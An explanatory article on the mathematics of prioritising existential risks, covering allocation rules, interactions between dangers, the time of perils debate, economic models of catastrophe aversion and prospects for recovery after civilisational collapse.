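One simple assumption leads to this rule. Suppose that each time the world doubles its spending on a danger, it removes the same share of that danger, say a tenth. Removing A entirely would gain 19.6 points, removing B 1.6 and removing C 0.078, so Ord's rule would divide $100 million roughly like this:

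| Danger | Spending | Gain from removing a tenth of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A | $92.1 million | 1.96 points |
| B | $7.5 million | 0.16 points |
| C | $0.37 million | 0.0078 points |

Doubling spending on C gains 1/250 as much as doubling spending on A, but it also costs 1/250 as much. The next dollar therefore gains about the same whichever danger it is spent on, so there is no reason to move money between them. If returns were constant and one point cost the same everywhere, C would have received nothing. How returns change with spending matters much more here than the small correction for multiplying survival probabilities.

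Under this assumption, spending on a rare danger can do more good than spending on a common one if the world has neglected the rare one. If the world spent $92.1 million on A but only $50,000 on C, the next dollar would do about seven times as much good on C as on A. C would lose this advantage once its funding reached about $370,000. So even a strong case for more work on a rare danger may justify only a small increase in funding.

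Low spending on a danger doesn't alone prove that the next dollar will achieve much, since people may have stayed away because they can't do anything about it. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* also asks whether money is a sensible measure of neglectedness. Two $1 million pandemic projects may achieve very different amounts, yet both reduce measured neglect equally. A better measure would count the useful work already done, but that is harder to find out than a budget.

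According to the same notes, returns may not diminish at all, or at least not at first. If a mission to deflect an asteroid costs $500 million, the first $400 million may buy nothing if nobody supplies the rest. In such cases returns rise before they fall, and a grant to a neglected danger may be too small to help. Research can also have rising returns because the first discovery may show people what to try next. The notes suggest that if nobody knows which dangers are more tractable, perhaps a substantial part of the budget should go to finding out and to making the dangers more tractable.

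The best division of effort for the world may not be the best for one person. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* reports Ord's view that individuals and small groups will probably do best by concentrating on a single risk. The mathematics supports this view as long as their contribution is too small to use up the best opportunities. In the 4% and 40% case, for example, a decision-maker with less than a fifth of the full budget should spend it all on the first catastrophe, while a larger budget should be split.

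Ord thinks individuals should also consider what they are good at. The notes give two possible reasons to doubt this. Some dangers may be so much more important than others that people should spend years retraining to work on them. Or every danger may need so many kinds of work that almost anyone can find a suitable job on any of them, in which case skill wouldn't be much of a reason to choose a rare danger over a common one. The second possibility seems likely for lawyers and administrators, but less likely for astronomers.

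### Why progress on one danger helps work on the others

Removing either danger helps more once the other is gone. Removing B raises the chance of survival by 1.6 percentage points while A stands at 20%, and by 2.0 points once A is gone. Removing A raises it by 19.6 points while B remains, and by 20 points without B.

| Starting point | Gain from removing A | Gain from removing B |
|---|---|---|
| The other danger remains | 19.6 points | 1.6 points |
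| The other danger is gone | 20 points | 2.0 points |

Removing both dangers gains 21.6 points in either order, which is 0.4 points more than the sum of the two gains in the first row. The extra gain comes from futures in which both dangers would have struck, so removing only one wouldn't have saved anybody. Work on different existential dangers is therefore complementary in the economic sense that doing one makes the other more valuable.

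The effect is greater when the dangers are larger. If humanity faces three independent dangers of 50% each, its chance of survival is 12.5%. Removing one danger raises that chance to 25%, removing a second raises it to 50%, and removing the third raises it to 100%. Removing the last danger therefore gains four times as much as removing the first, although the three are identical. Work on each danger can have diminishing returns even when removing one danger after another has increasing returns.

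People who work on rare dangers benefit when work on common ones succeeds, even when they compete for the same grants. A funder should also use the probability A will have after others have worked to reduce it, rather than the probability it would have if nobody acted. If others will probably halve A from 20% to 10%, cutting B by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.90 points instead of 0.80. Ord's estimates already assume that humanity responds to the dangers, so they include at least some of this adjustment.

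Ord discusses these effects in chapter 6 and Appendix D of *The Precipice*, and concludes that larger risks are disproportionately more important than smaller ones, especially if the risks tend to strike in the same futures. A and B illustrate the first point, since A is ten times as likely as B but removing A gains just over twelve times as much.

We can check the second part with a procedure that *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* attributes to Ord, in which we start from independent dangers and then try the extremes. The table also includes the earlier case in which A and B are both more likely if the great powers are hostile. Throughout the table, we assume that removing one danger doesn't change the probability of the other.

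| How A and B are related | Gain from removing A | Gain from removing B |
|---|---|---|
| They never strike in the same future | 20 points | 2 points |
| They are independent | 19.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Both are likelier when the great powers are hostile | 19.4 points | 1.4 points |
| B strikes only where A also strikes | 18 points | nothing |

A project that *prevents* B lowers the total by the full two points, as the first row shows, because humanity survives in every future where B would have happened. The earlier figure for *learning* that B is impossible was only 1.6 points, if at most one of the two can happen, because that news also made A slightly more likely.

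Correlation reduces the gain from removing the rare danger much more than the gain from removing the common one. Between the first row and the last, the gain from removing A falls by a tenth, while the gain from removing B falls to zero. This also makes Grilo's approximation less reassuring, because it assumes independence as well as small probabilities. Even if A had a probability of only 1% and B of 0.1%, removing B would gain nothing if B struck only where A did. Ord expects most pairs of risks to have some positive correlation. If he is right, the simple sum overstates the value of work on rare dangers, though probably not by much unless the correlation is strong.

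When dangers are correlated, people can also work on whatever makes several of them more likely at once. Ord guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk of the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war with one another. With a total risk of 1 in 6, that is more than one percentage point, over ten times his estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause.

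In the invented case, humanity's chance of surviving A and B is about 95% if the great powers are friendly and 63% if they are hostile. Making friendly relations one percentage point more likely therefore raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.32 points. Someone working on B alone would have to eliminate almost a quarter of B's risk to achieve the same gain. Ord still prioritizes work on particular dangers because he thinks broad efforts like this are less neglected.

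## Is removing a small danger worth less when larger ones remain?

Within one century, dangers A and B make only a modest difference to the value of removing danger C. But if A and B recur every century, humanity's future will probably be short even without C, and removing C can be worth hundreds of times less.

### A model with many centuries

Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) proposed a simple model on which reducing existential risk is worth a great deal, but not an overwhelming amount. Adamczewski's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017) developed another simple model. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) builds on both.

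The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

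V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project reduces the risk in this century only. If humanity survives the century, it gets v plus a future worth V, which comes to v/r. A project that takes d off the risk is therefore worth

dv/r

If the project instead removes a share f of the risk, then d = fr, and the project is worth fr × v/r, or

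fv

The value of cutting risk by a given proportion does not depend on the initial risk, r. When r is high, a 10% cut removes more percentage points, but the future it protects is proportionally shorter. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century, and so is halving a risk of 2%. An absolute cut, however, is worth less when r is high. If v is the value of one century, taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v.

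For C, the model gives these results:

| Dangers in every century | Gain in survival from removing C this century | What survival is worth | What removing C is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.1 points | 1,000v | v |
| A, B and C | 0.078 points | 4.6v | 0.0036v |

Removing C is worth about 277 times less in the second row. The overlap within this century accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and the shorter future accounts for the remaining factor of 217.

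The shorter future also reduces the value of work on A and B. With all three dangers recurring, removing A for this century is worth 0.90v and removing B is worth 0.074v. The three rank in the same order as they did over a single century, so someone choosing between them has no new reason to avoid C. The reduction matters more to someone choosing between work on C and, say, treating malaria. Even then, 0.0036v is not a small amount, since it is worth about four months of life for the whole of humanity.

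### When high risk weakens the case for reducing it

Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, far more than fighting poverty or disease. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that the first belief undermines the second. In the simple model, no project that affects only this century can be worth more than v, the value of a century of human life. A project that removes a trillionth of this century's risk is therefore worth a trillionth of v. With eight billion people alive, that is about ten months of life for one person. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

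Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes a reversal in the debate. People who try to win support for reducing existential risk by arguing that it is high may be helping their opponents.

The same paper revises a published estimate for a rare danger. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion on biosecurity to remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe. They assumed such a catastrophe would destroy 10^16 years of human life, which is ten billion people living for a million years. Using one of their three models, they estimated the risk at only 0.005–0.014% per century and still found that the spending would save a year of life for every $18–50.

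Their calculation leaves out everything else that could end humanity during those million years. When Thorstad adds the other dangers, the cost rises steeply:

| Total risk per century | How long the biosecurity spending helps | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Other dangers left out | always | $18–50 |
| 20% | always | $7,100–20,000 |
| 20% | this century only | $35,000–100,000 |
| 1% | this century only | $1,800–5,000 |

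For comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities spend about $100 per year of life saved. The spending is more cost-effective than those charities in the first row and much less cost-effective in the others.

But the size of the biological danger matters as much as the background risk. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, hundreds of times higher than the figures in this model. With that estimate, the $35,000–100,000 in the third row would fall to about $150, close to the cost of the charities.

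### Growing value and lasting cuts

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them or live better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first if value grows linearly, 100 times as much if it grows quadratically, and 1,000 times as much if it grows cubically. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

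| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes the project more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low, because humanity then has a good chance of reaching the most valuable centuries. With linear growth, for example, the formula changes from fv to fv/r.

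Cubic growth could happen if humanity settled space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that this will happen. Demographers expect the population to peak this century and then decline, and in one projection he cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

Cuts that last longer than a century are also worth more. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth Nv. Removing a share f of the risk from every future century is worth

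(v/r) × f/(1 − f)

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five ninths of a century, while permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that anyone today could have such a lasting effect.

The formula for permanent cuts also has a consequence for rare dangers. Suppose people could remove C from every century, and not just from this one:

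| Dangers already removed for good | What removing C for good is worth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.017v |
| A | 2.3v |
| A and B | no limit |

The last entry is infinite only because the model has no other dangers, and a real civilisation would eventually face the death of the Sun. But removing a rare danger does become more valuable as other dangers are removed, so one that is hardly worth removing today could become very important once humanity has dealt with the common ones.

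### The time of perils

The simple model uses the same r for this century's risk and for the risk in every later century. These have opposite effects. More risk now gives a project more to remove, while more risk later leaves a shorter future to protect. We can see this by letting the two differ and again cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

| | Later centuries at 20% | Later centuries at 0.1% |
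|---|---|---|
| This century at 20% | 0.1v | 20v |
| This century at 0.1% | 0.0005v | 0.1v |

Thorstad's result that the level of risk makes no difference applies when comparing the top left cell of this table with the bottom right. For someone who thinks the risk is high now and will be low later, the relevant cell is the top right, where the same project is worth 200 times as much as in either of those cells.

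The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan described how a civilisation might acquire the power to destroy itself and then either learn to control that power or perish.

If the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to q, a project that removes a share f of this century's risk is worth

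fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is at most v. The second covers the safe period. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future, and it can be enormous if q is tiny.

Thorstad agrees that a later fall in risk could make reducing risk now astronomically valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Let v be the value of one century of human existence. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. With ten dangerous centuries it is worth 27v, and with fifty it is worth 0.1v, about the same as if the risk never fell. If the later risk is 1% instead of 0.01%, the cut is worth only 1.6v even with two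 dangerous centuries.

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

We can apply the same reasoning to C. Suppose A and B disappear after some number of centuries, while C stays at 0.1% forever:

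| How long A and B last | What removing C for this century is worth |
|---|---|
| They never exist | v |
| This century only | 0.78v |
| 2 centuries | 0.61v |
| 5 centuries | 0.30v |
| 10 centuries | 0.09v |
| 20 centuries | 0.01v |
| Forever | 0.0036v |

Larger dangers greatly reduce the value of removing a small one only if the larger ones keep recurring. If A and B are problems only this century, they reduce C's importance by about a fifth.

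### Rethink Priorities' general model

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model so that risk and value can follow almost any path. It works in years instead of centuries. If rₜ is the risk in year t and vₜ is the value of that year, the expected value of the future is

v₁(1 − r₁) + v₂(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + v₃(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) + …

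A project's value is this sum with the project minus the sum without it. The model keeps two of the earlier assumptions, that nothing of value follows extinction and that projects remove a share of the risk.

In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for the next hundred years, or 20% over the century, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. If the risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth about 2.5 years.

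Muñoz Morán also considers a smaller, more realistic project that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. The table shows the project's value, measured in years of a world like ours.

| Path of the risk | Value stays constant | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| One time of perils | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two times of perils | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 |

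A time of perils, in which risk is high now but later falls, makes the project 18 times as valuable if value stays constant and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. Growth and safety each make the other more valuable, because growth adds little if civilisation ends early. Most of the astronomical value therefore depends on two separate predictions about the distant future: that risk will fall and that value will grow.

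A second dangerous period reduces this project's value by less than a fifth. If the project's effect lasted 2,000 years instead of five, a second period would raise its value by about 22%, because the project would also help humanity survive that one. Muñoz Morán suspects that few effects last more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same work a little later.

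### Will the risk really fall?

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. People who think risk is high today usually point to new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore need a reason to expect that risk will fall anyway, and *High risk, low reward* examines three.

One reason existential risk might fall is that humanity may grow wiser. Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. He thinks the risk has to fall by a factor of far more than twenty. But his calculation leaves out that unity could also remove causes of danger, such as arms races.

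Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk may climb for centuries, but it eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards the Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also requires the world to spend the right amount on safety, although every country would prefer others to pay.

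The remaining reason is space settlement. Living on two planets would help protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit both in quick succession, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only about 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an engineered disease or a hostile AI system that had already overcome everyone on Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are probably many thousands of years away.

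Several of his critics rely on the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils by managing all the other dangers, but he leaves it out.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues against treating every danger as recurring. Nuclear war can happen in any year as long as the weapons exist, but AI that far exceeds human abilities may arrive only once. Some suspected dangers may also be impossible, and so pose no risk in any century. If danger A is like this, surviving it once removes most of the risk, and work on C keeps most of its value.

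The same reply points out that nobody knows the rate of risk. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%. Using the average rate of 0.055% gives only 0.4%, because averaging the rates first ignores how much more likely humanity is to survive at the lower one.

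This kind of uncertainty helps a project that removes a known number of percentage points of risk. If r is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, taking 0.1 percentage points off it is worth either 0.005v or 0.5v, and the average of these is about 25 times the figure we would get from the average risk. The uncertainty doesn't help a project that removes a share f of this century's risk if the risk is the same in all centuries, because that is worth fv whatever the rate is. A comment under *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* notes that the expected value of the future can even be infinite if the long-run rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

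*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that the chance of lasting safety is 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure is a subjective judgement. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity before it gets there. Together, these make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable, but if the future could hold 10^52 people, a hundredth of its value is still astronomical.

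Rethink Priorities is more doubtful in *Charting the precipice*. It lists 18 premises that may be needed for the version in which well-designed AI makes humanity safe. For example, AI has to be dangerous now but later able to solve the other dangers permanently. The future also has to be long, large and good. Rethink Priorities gives no exact probabilities, but considers it reasonable to think the whole story has less than a 1% chance of being true. It also accepts that some of the premises may be unnecessary. The 1% figure applies only to this detailed version, and humanity might become safe in some other way.

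If there is a 1% chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and otherwise the risk stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7v. That is 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%, and nearly all of it comes from a possibility that is 99% likely to be false. This will not reassure people who distrust small chances of huge gains. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* adds that the case for reducing risk used to need only a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also needs a technology that can remove all the other dangers.

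Thorstad's mathematics is correct, and it refutes the idea that high risk automatically makes prevention more valuable. But a constant risk of 20% per century for thousands of centuries is a strong assumption, and few people who give high estimates of the risk this century believe it.

### The Paradox of Doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Thorstad's by studying impatience. People value a benefit less if it comes later, partly because they may die before enjoying it. Growiec and Prettner ask whether the risk of human extinction has the same effect as the risk of one's own death.

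In their model, everyone has the same chance m of dying in each period, whatever their age, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. There are no other reasons for impatience. A selfish person therefore multiplies the value of a benefit t periods away by

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

and doesn't care which of the two risks is responsible. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves also takes account of the birth rate b, and multiplies by

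(1 − m)^t × (1 + b)^t × (1 − M)^t

If births exactly replace deaths, the first two factors cancel and only the risk of extinction remains. Children can enjoy what their parents did not live to see, but extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which descendants matter only for the genes they share. Each child carries about half of a parent's genes, so having children offsets only part of the risk of death.

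Paradoxically, people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for benefits in the distant future, including the benefits of preventing extinction. If M is 0.1% a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. If M is 1%, it keeps about 60%. Growiec and Prettner fear a vicious circle in which more danger leads to less prevention, and then to still more danger. The one exception they allow is that people may support a project if they believe it will lower M.

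That exception is large, since anyone who pays for prevention presumably hopes it will work. The model also doesn't include a decision about how much to spend on prevention. It shows how extinction risk affects impatience, and the economists infer the effect on prevention spending from that. If we add a simple prevention project to the model, the result depends on how long the project reduces the risk. With a constant population and a constant benefit u in each period, the whole future is worth u/M. Removing a share f of the risk in one period is worth fu, whatever M is, which is Thorstad's result again. Removing the same share permanently is worth less when M is high.

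The paradox is most convincing for slow projects. If research needs 50 years to produce a defence and the risk is 1% a year, there is a 40% chance that humanity will die out before the defence is ready. The paradox is much less convincing for a danger that people can reduce now and that will soon pass. The model keeps M constant, so it can't represent a time of perils.

### Competing causes of death

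Health economists have studied the same question for individuals. William Dow, Tomas Philipson and Xavier Sala-i-Martin argued that progress against one disease makes it more worthwhile to prevent others, just as removing A makes it more worthwhile to remove B.

Louis Eeckhoudt and James Hammitt studied how much people will pay for a small reduction in one risk when they face another. A competing risk makes the reduction less useful, but it also makes money less useful, because people may not live to spend it. If money has no value to them after their death, the two effects cancel and they will pay as much as they would without the competing risk. If they want to leave money to heirs, it keeps some of its value after they die, so they will pay less for the reduction.

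If A causes human extinction, any money saved for later centuries is lost, along with the benefit of having removed C. High background risk therefore favours helping people who are alive now, but it doesn't favour saving for the distant future over preventing extinction.

Humanity also differs from a person in having no known equivalent of ageing. A person's risk of death eventually rises with age, so an 80-year-old who survives cancer can't expect to live another thousand years. Humanity's existential risk may stay high, but it may also fall and remain low for a very long time, and most of the value in the time of perils model comes from that possibility.

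Medicine also deals with many people whose deaths are largely independent. Suppose a million people each face individual risks of dying with the same probabilities as A, B and C. A vaccine against C would save about 784 people who would also escape A and B, and a health service could rely on that number. If A, B and C are instead dangers to humanity as a whole, removing C has a 0.078% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one.

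## Does the answer change if civilisation can survive the catastrophe?

If danger A would end humanity, its presence reduces the value of removing danger C. If A would only make people much poorer, its presence can increase that value, because the survivors still benefit from escaping C and a further loss hurts them more than it would hurt rich people.

The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters that civilisation survives. Each disaster cuts consumption, the goods and services people use, by some fraction. They measure the benefit of averting a disaster as society's *willingness to pay*, the largest share of its consumption that it would permanently give up to remove the danger.

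Willingness to pay depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth twice as much to them if relative risk aversion is 1, four times as much if it is 2, and eight times as much if it is 3. Economists who study financial markets usually put it between 2 and 5.

### Two disasters that each halve consumption

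Martin and Pindyck start with a simple example. People consume one unit today and would consume one unit at a later date if no disaster struck. Two disasters will certainly strike before then unless people avert them, and each halves later consumption. People will therefore consume 1 unit at the later date if they avert both, 0.5 if they avert one and 0.25 if they avert neither.

With a risk aversion of 2, the welfare from consuming C is −1/C. The numbers are negative, but only comparisons matter, and a number closer to zero is better. If people avert neither disaster, their welfare over the two dates is −(1 + 4) = −5. If they avert one by giving up a share w of their consumption at both dates, it is

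−(1 + 2)/(1 − w)

This equals −5 when w is 0.40, so they would pay up to 40% of their consumption. If there were only one disaster, they would compare −3 with −2/(1 − w) and pay at most 33%, so the second disaster makes it more valuable to avert the first.

Averting both is worth 60% of consumption, and not the 80% that we get by adding 40% and 40%. Now suppose that averting either one costs 35%:

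| What people avert | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither disaster | −5 |
| One disaster | −4.62 |
| Both disasters | −4.73 |

Averting either disaster is worth 40% and costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But it is best to avert exactly one. Once people have paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

Background risk has two effects here. It makes the loss from a disaster smaller in absolute terms, because halving 0.5 costs people less than halving 1. It also makes each lost unit matter more, because they are poorer. Which effect is larger depends on risk aversion, as we can see by repeating the calculation with other values:

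| Relative risk aversion | Willingness to pay if there is one disaster | Willingness to pay if a second looms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 37% | 46% |

Background risk raises willingness to pay only when risk aversion is above 1, because people's need then grows faster than their losses shrink. When risk aversion is exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

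### Why it can be wrong to start with the worst disaster

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, disasters of several kinds arrive at random and can happen repeatedly. If averting a disaster is worth a share w of consumption and costs a share τ, and risk aversion is η, they define its benefit and cost in terms of welfare as

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of disasters to avert is the one with the highest score:

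(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. Benefits add while costs multiply, so each extra project has to clear a higher hurdle than the last.

They give an example with three disasters and a risk aversion of 2. Averting the worst disaster is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either of the two lesser disasters is worth three eighths of consumption and costs a fifth of it.

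| What people avert | Score |
|---|---|
| One lesser disaster | 1.28 |
| The worst disaster | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The worst and one lesser disaster | 1.39 |
| Both lesser disasters | 1.41 |

If people can avert only one disaster, they should avert the worst. Without that limit, the best plan is to avert the two lesser disasters and not the worst. This costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than the 33% for averting the worst, and brings a larger total benefit. Someone who averts the worst first will add one lesser disaster, for a score of 1.39, and then stop because adding the other lowers the score.

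Small disasters can also compete with large ones for resources if there are enough of them. Suppose there are many identical disasters, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. People should avert only 17 of them if their risk aversion is 2, and only six if it is 4. The combined cost of averting that many makes people poor enough that another 1.5% is too much to give up.

A large disaster may then no longer be worth averting. If risk aversion is 4 and there are many small disasters, each of which costs 0.5% to avert and is worth 1% to avert, then averting a large one at a cost of 5% makes sense only if doing so is worth at least 8.7%. Without the small disasters, averting the large one would make sense if it were worth more than 5%.

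### Seven real dangers

Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven dangers, using what they call very rough numbers. The last two columns show society's willingness to pay to avert each danger and whether it belongs in the best set.

| Danger | Chance per year | Average loss | Cost of averting it | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
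| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

Averting any one of the dangers is worth more than it costs, but the best plan is to avert five of them if risk aversion is 2 and four if it is 4.

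The climate and bioterrorism rows show that averting a rarer catastrophe can be worth more if it is more severe. The climate catastrophe is a tenth as likely, and its expected loss per year is smaller, at 0.08% of consumption against 0.12%. Yet averting it is worth slightly more at a risk aversion of 2 and more than twice as much at 4. In the model, a climate catastrophe has a 1 in 16 chance of destroying more than half of consumption, while a bioterrorist attack has almost no chance of doing so. High risk aversion gives such large losses much more weight.

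Martin and Pindyck's inputs are too weak to settle what governments should do. For nuclear terrorism, they average two published rates that differ by a factor of 14. Their rates for floods, storms and earthquakes are the average number of disasters per country per year, while their climate figures are for the whole world. They also assume that the chance of a climate catastrophe stays constant, although they think it is more likely to rise.

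Martin and Pindyck leave out asteroids and nuclear war because they consider them much less likely. Their model also couldn't easily include extinction, because when risk aversion is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a tiny chance of losing everything could outweigh all other considerations. The model works only if near-total losses are rare enough, and at a risk aversion of 5, their own climate figures would fail this condition. The model therefore supports giving extra weight to severe disasters, but we can't use it to work out how much weight extinction should get.

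### Disasters that kill

Some disasters kill people without making the survivors much poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extend their model to cover these disasters. They use the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of a thousand people would pay $9,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $9 million. Martin and Pindyck set this value at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, near the middle of published estimates.

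A death is then as bad for society as a permanent 88% cut in one person's consumption, if risk aversion is 2. A disaster that kills 5% of the population, roughly like the Spanish flu of 1918–1919, is as bad as one that cuts everybody's consumption by 26%.

Martin and Pindyck estimate that, with a risk aversion of 3, society should be willing to pay about 10% of its consumption to avert pandemics that occur every 50 years on average and typically kill about 4% of people. If pandemics come twice as often and the risk from economic crises is also greater, the figure is 18%. The background threat of economic crises accounts for about 40% of the lower figure and 35% of the higher one. The model treats a death like a very large loss of consumption, so deaths also weigh more heavily when people expect to be poorer.

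These figures depend on applying a price for small risks to very large numbers of deaths. At that price, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of everything the United States will produce in the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay. If a life is worth three times lifetime consumption instead of seven, the willingness to pay to avert pandemics falls by about half but is still far more than countries spend on averting them.

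### When a rarer disaster is worse for the future

Willingness to pay measures a disaster by the losses it causes. People who care mainly about humanity's long-term future also want to know whether civilisation would recover, since a permanent collapse is an existential catastrophe too.

We can compare danger C, which has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, with a new danger, D, a collapse of civilisation that has a 5% chance of happening. The existential risk from D is 5% times the chance that humanity never recovers.

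| Chance of recovery after D | Existential risk from D | Compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005% | a twentieth |
| 99% | 0.05% | half |
| 98% | 0.1% | the same |
| 90% | 0.5% | five times |

C is 50 times rarer than D, but it is the greater existential risk if humanity's chance of recovering from D is above 98%. If D would kill 99% of people, it still causes about 50 times as many expected deaths this century as C, whether or not humanity recovers.

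A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, with books, tools and practical knowledge, which is a strong reason to expect survivors to rebuild eventually. But earlier generations have already used up much of the easily reached coal and oil, and a small, scattered population would be more vulnerable to further disasters. Nobody has seen a global civilisation collapse, so it is hard to say whether the chance of recovery is 90% or 99.9%, and the table shows how much that difference matters.

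### Could another intelligent species take our place?

Civilisation might recover even from human extinction if another species evolved human-like intelligence. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, therefore argues that a disaster's effect on other life also matters. A disease that kills only humans would leave apes and other clever animals alive, but a large enough asteroid might kill them too. A hostile AI could prevent any successor species from taking control of its own future.

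Suppose B has a 2% chance of happening and would kill only humans, while C has a 0.1% chance and would also destroy all other complex life. C is the greater threat to the long-term future only if successors would, on average, make up for more than 95% of what was lost when humanity died out. They would have to be almost certain to evolve and almost certain to do as well as we would have done. The possibility of successors is therefore unlikely to make a much rarer danger the more important one. It matters more when two dangers are about equally likely. In that case, if successors would make up for half of the loss, preventing the disaster that kills everything is worth twice as much as preventing the one that kills only humans.

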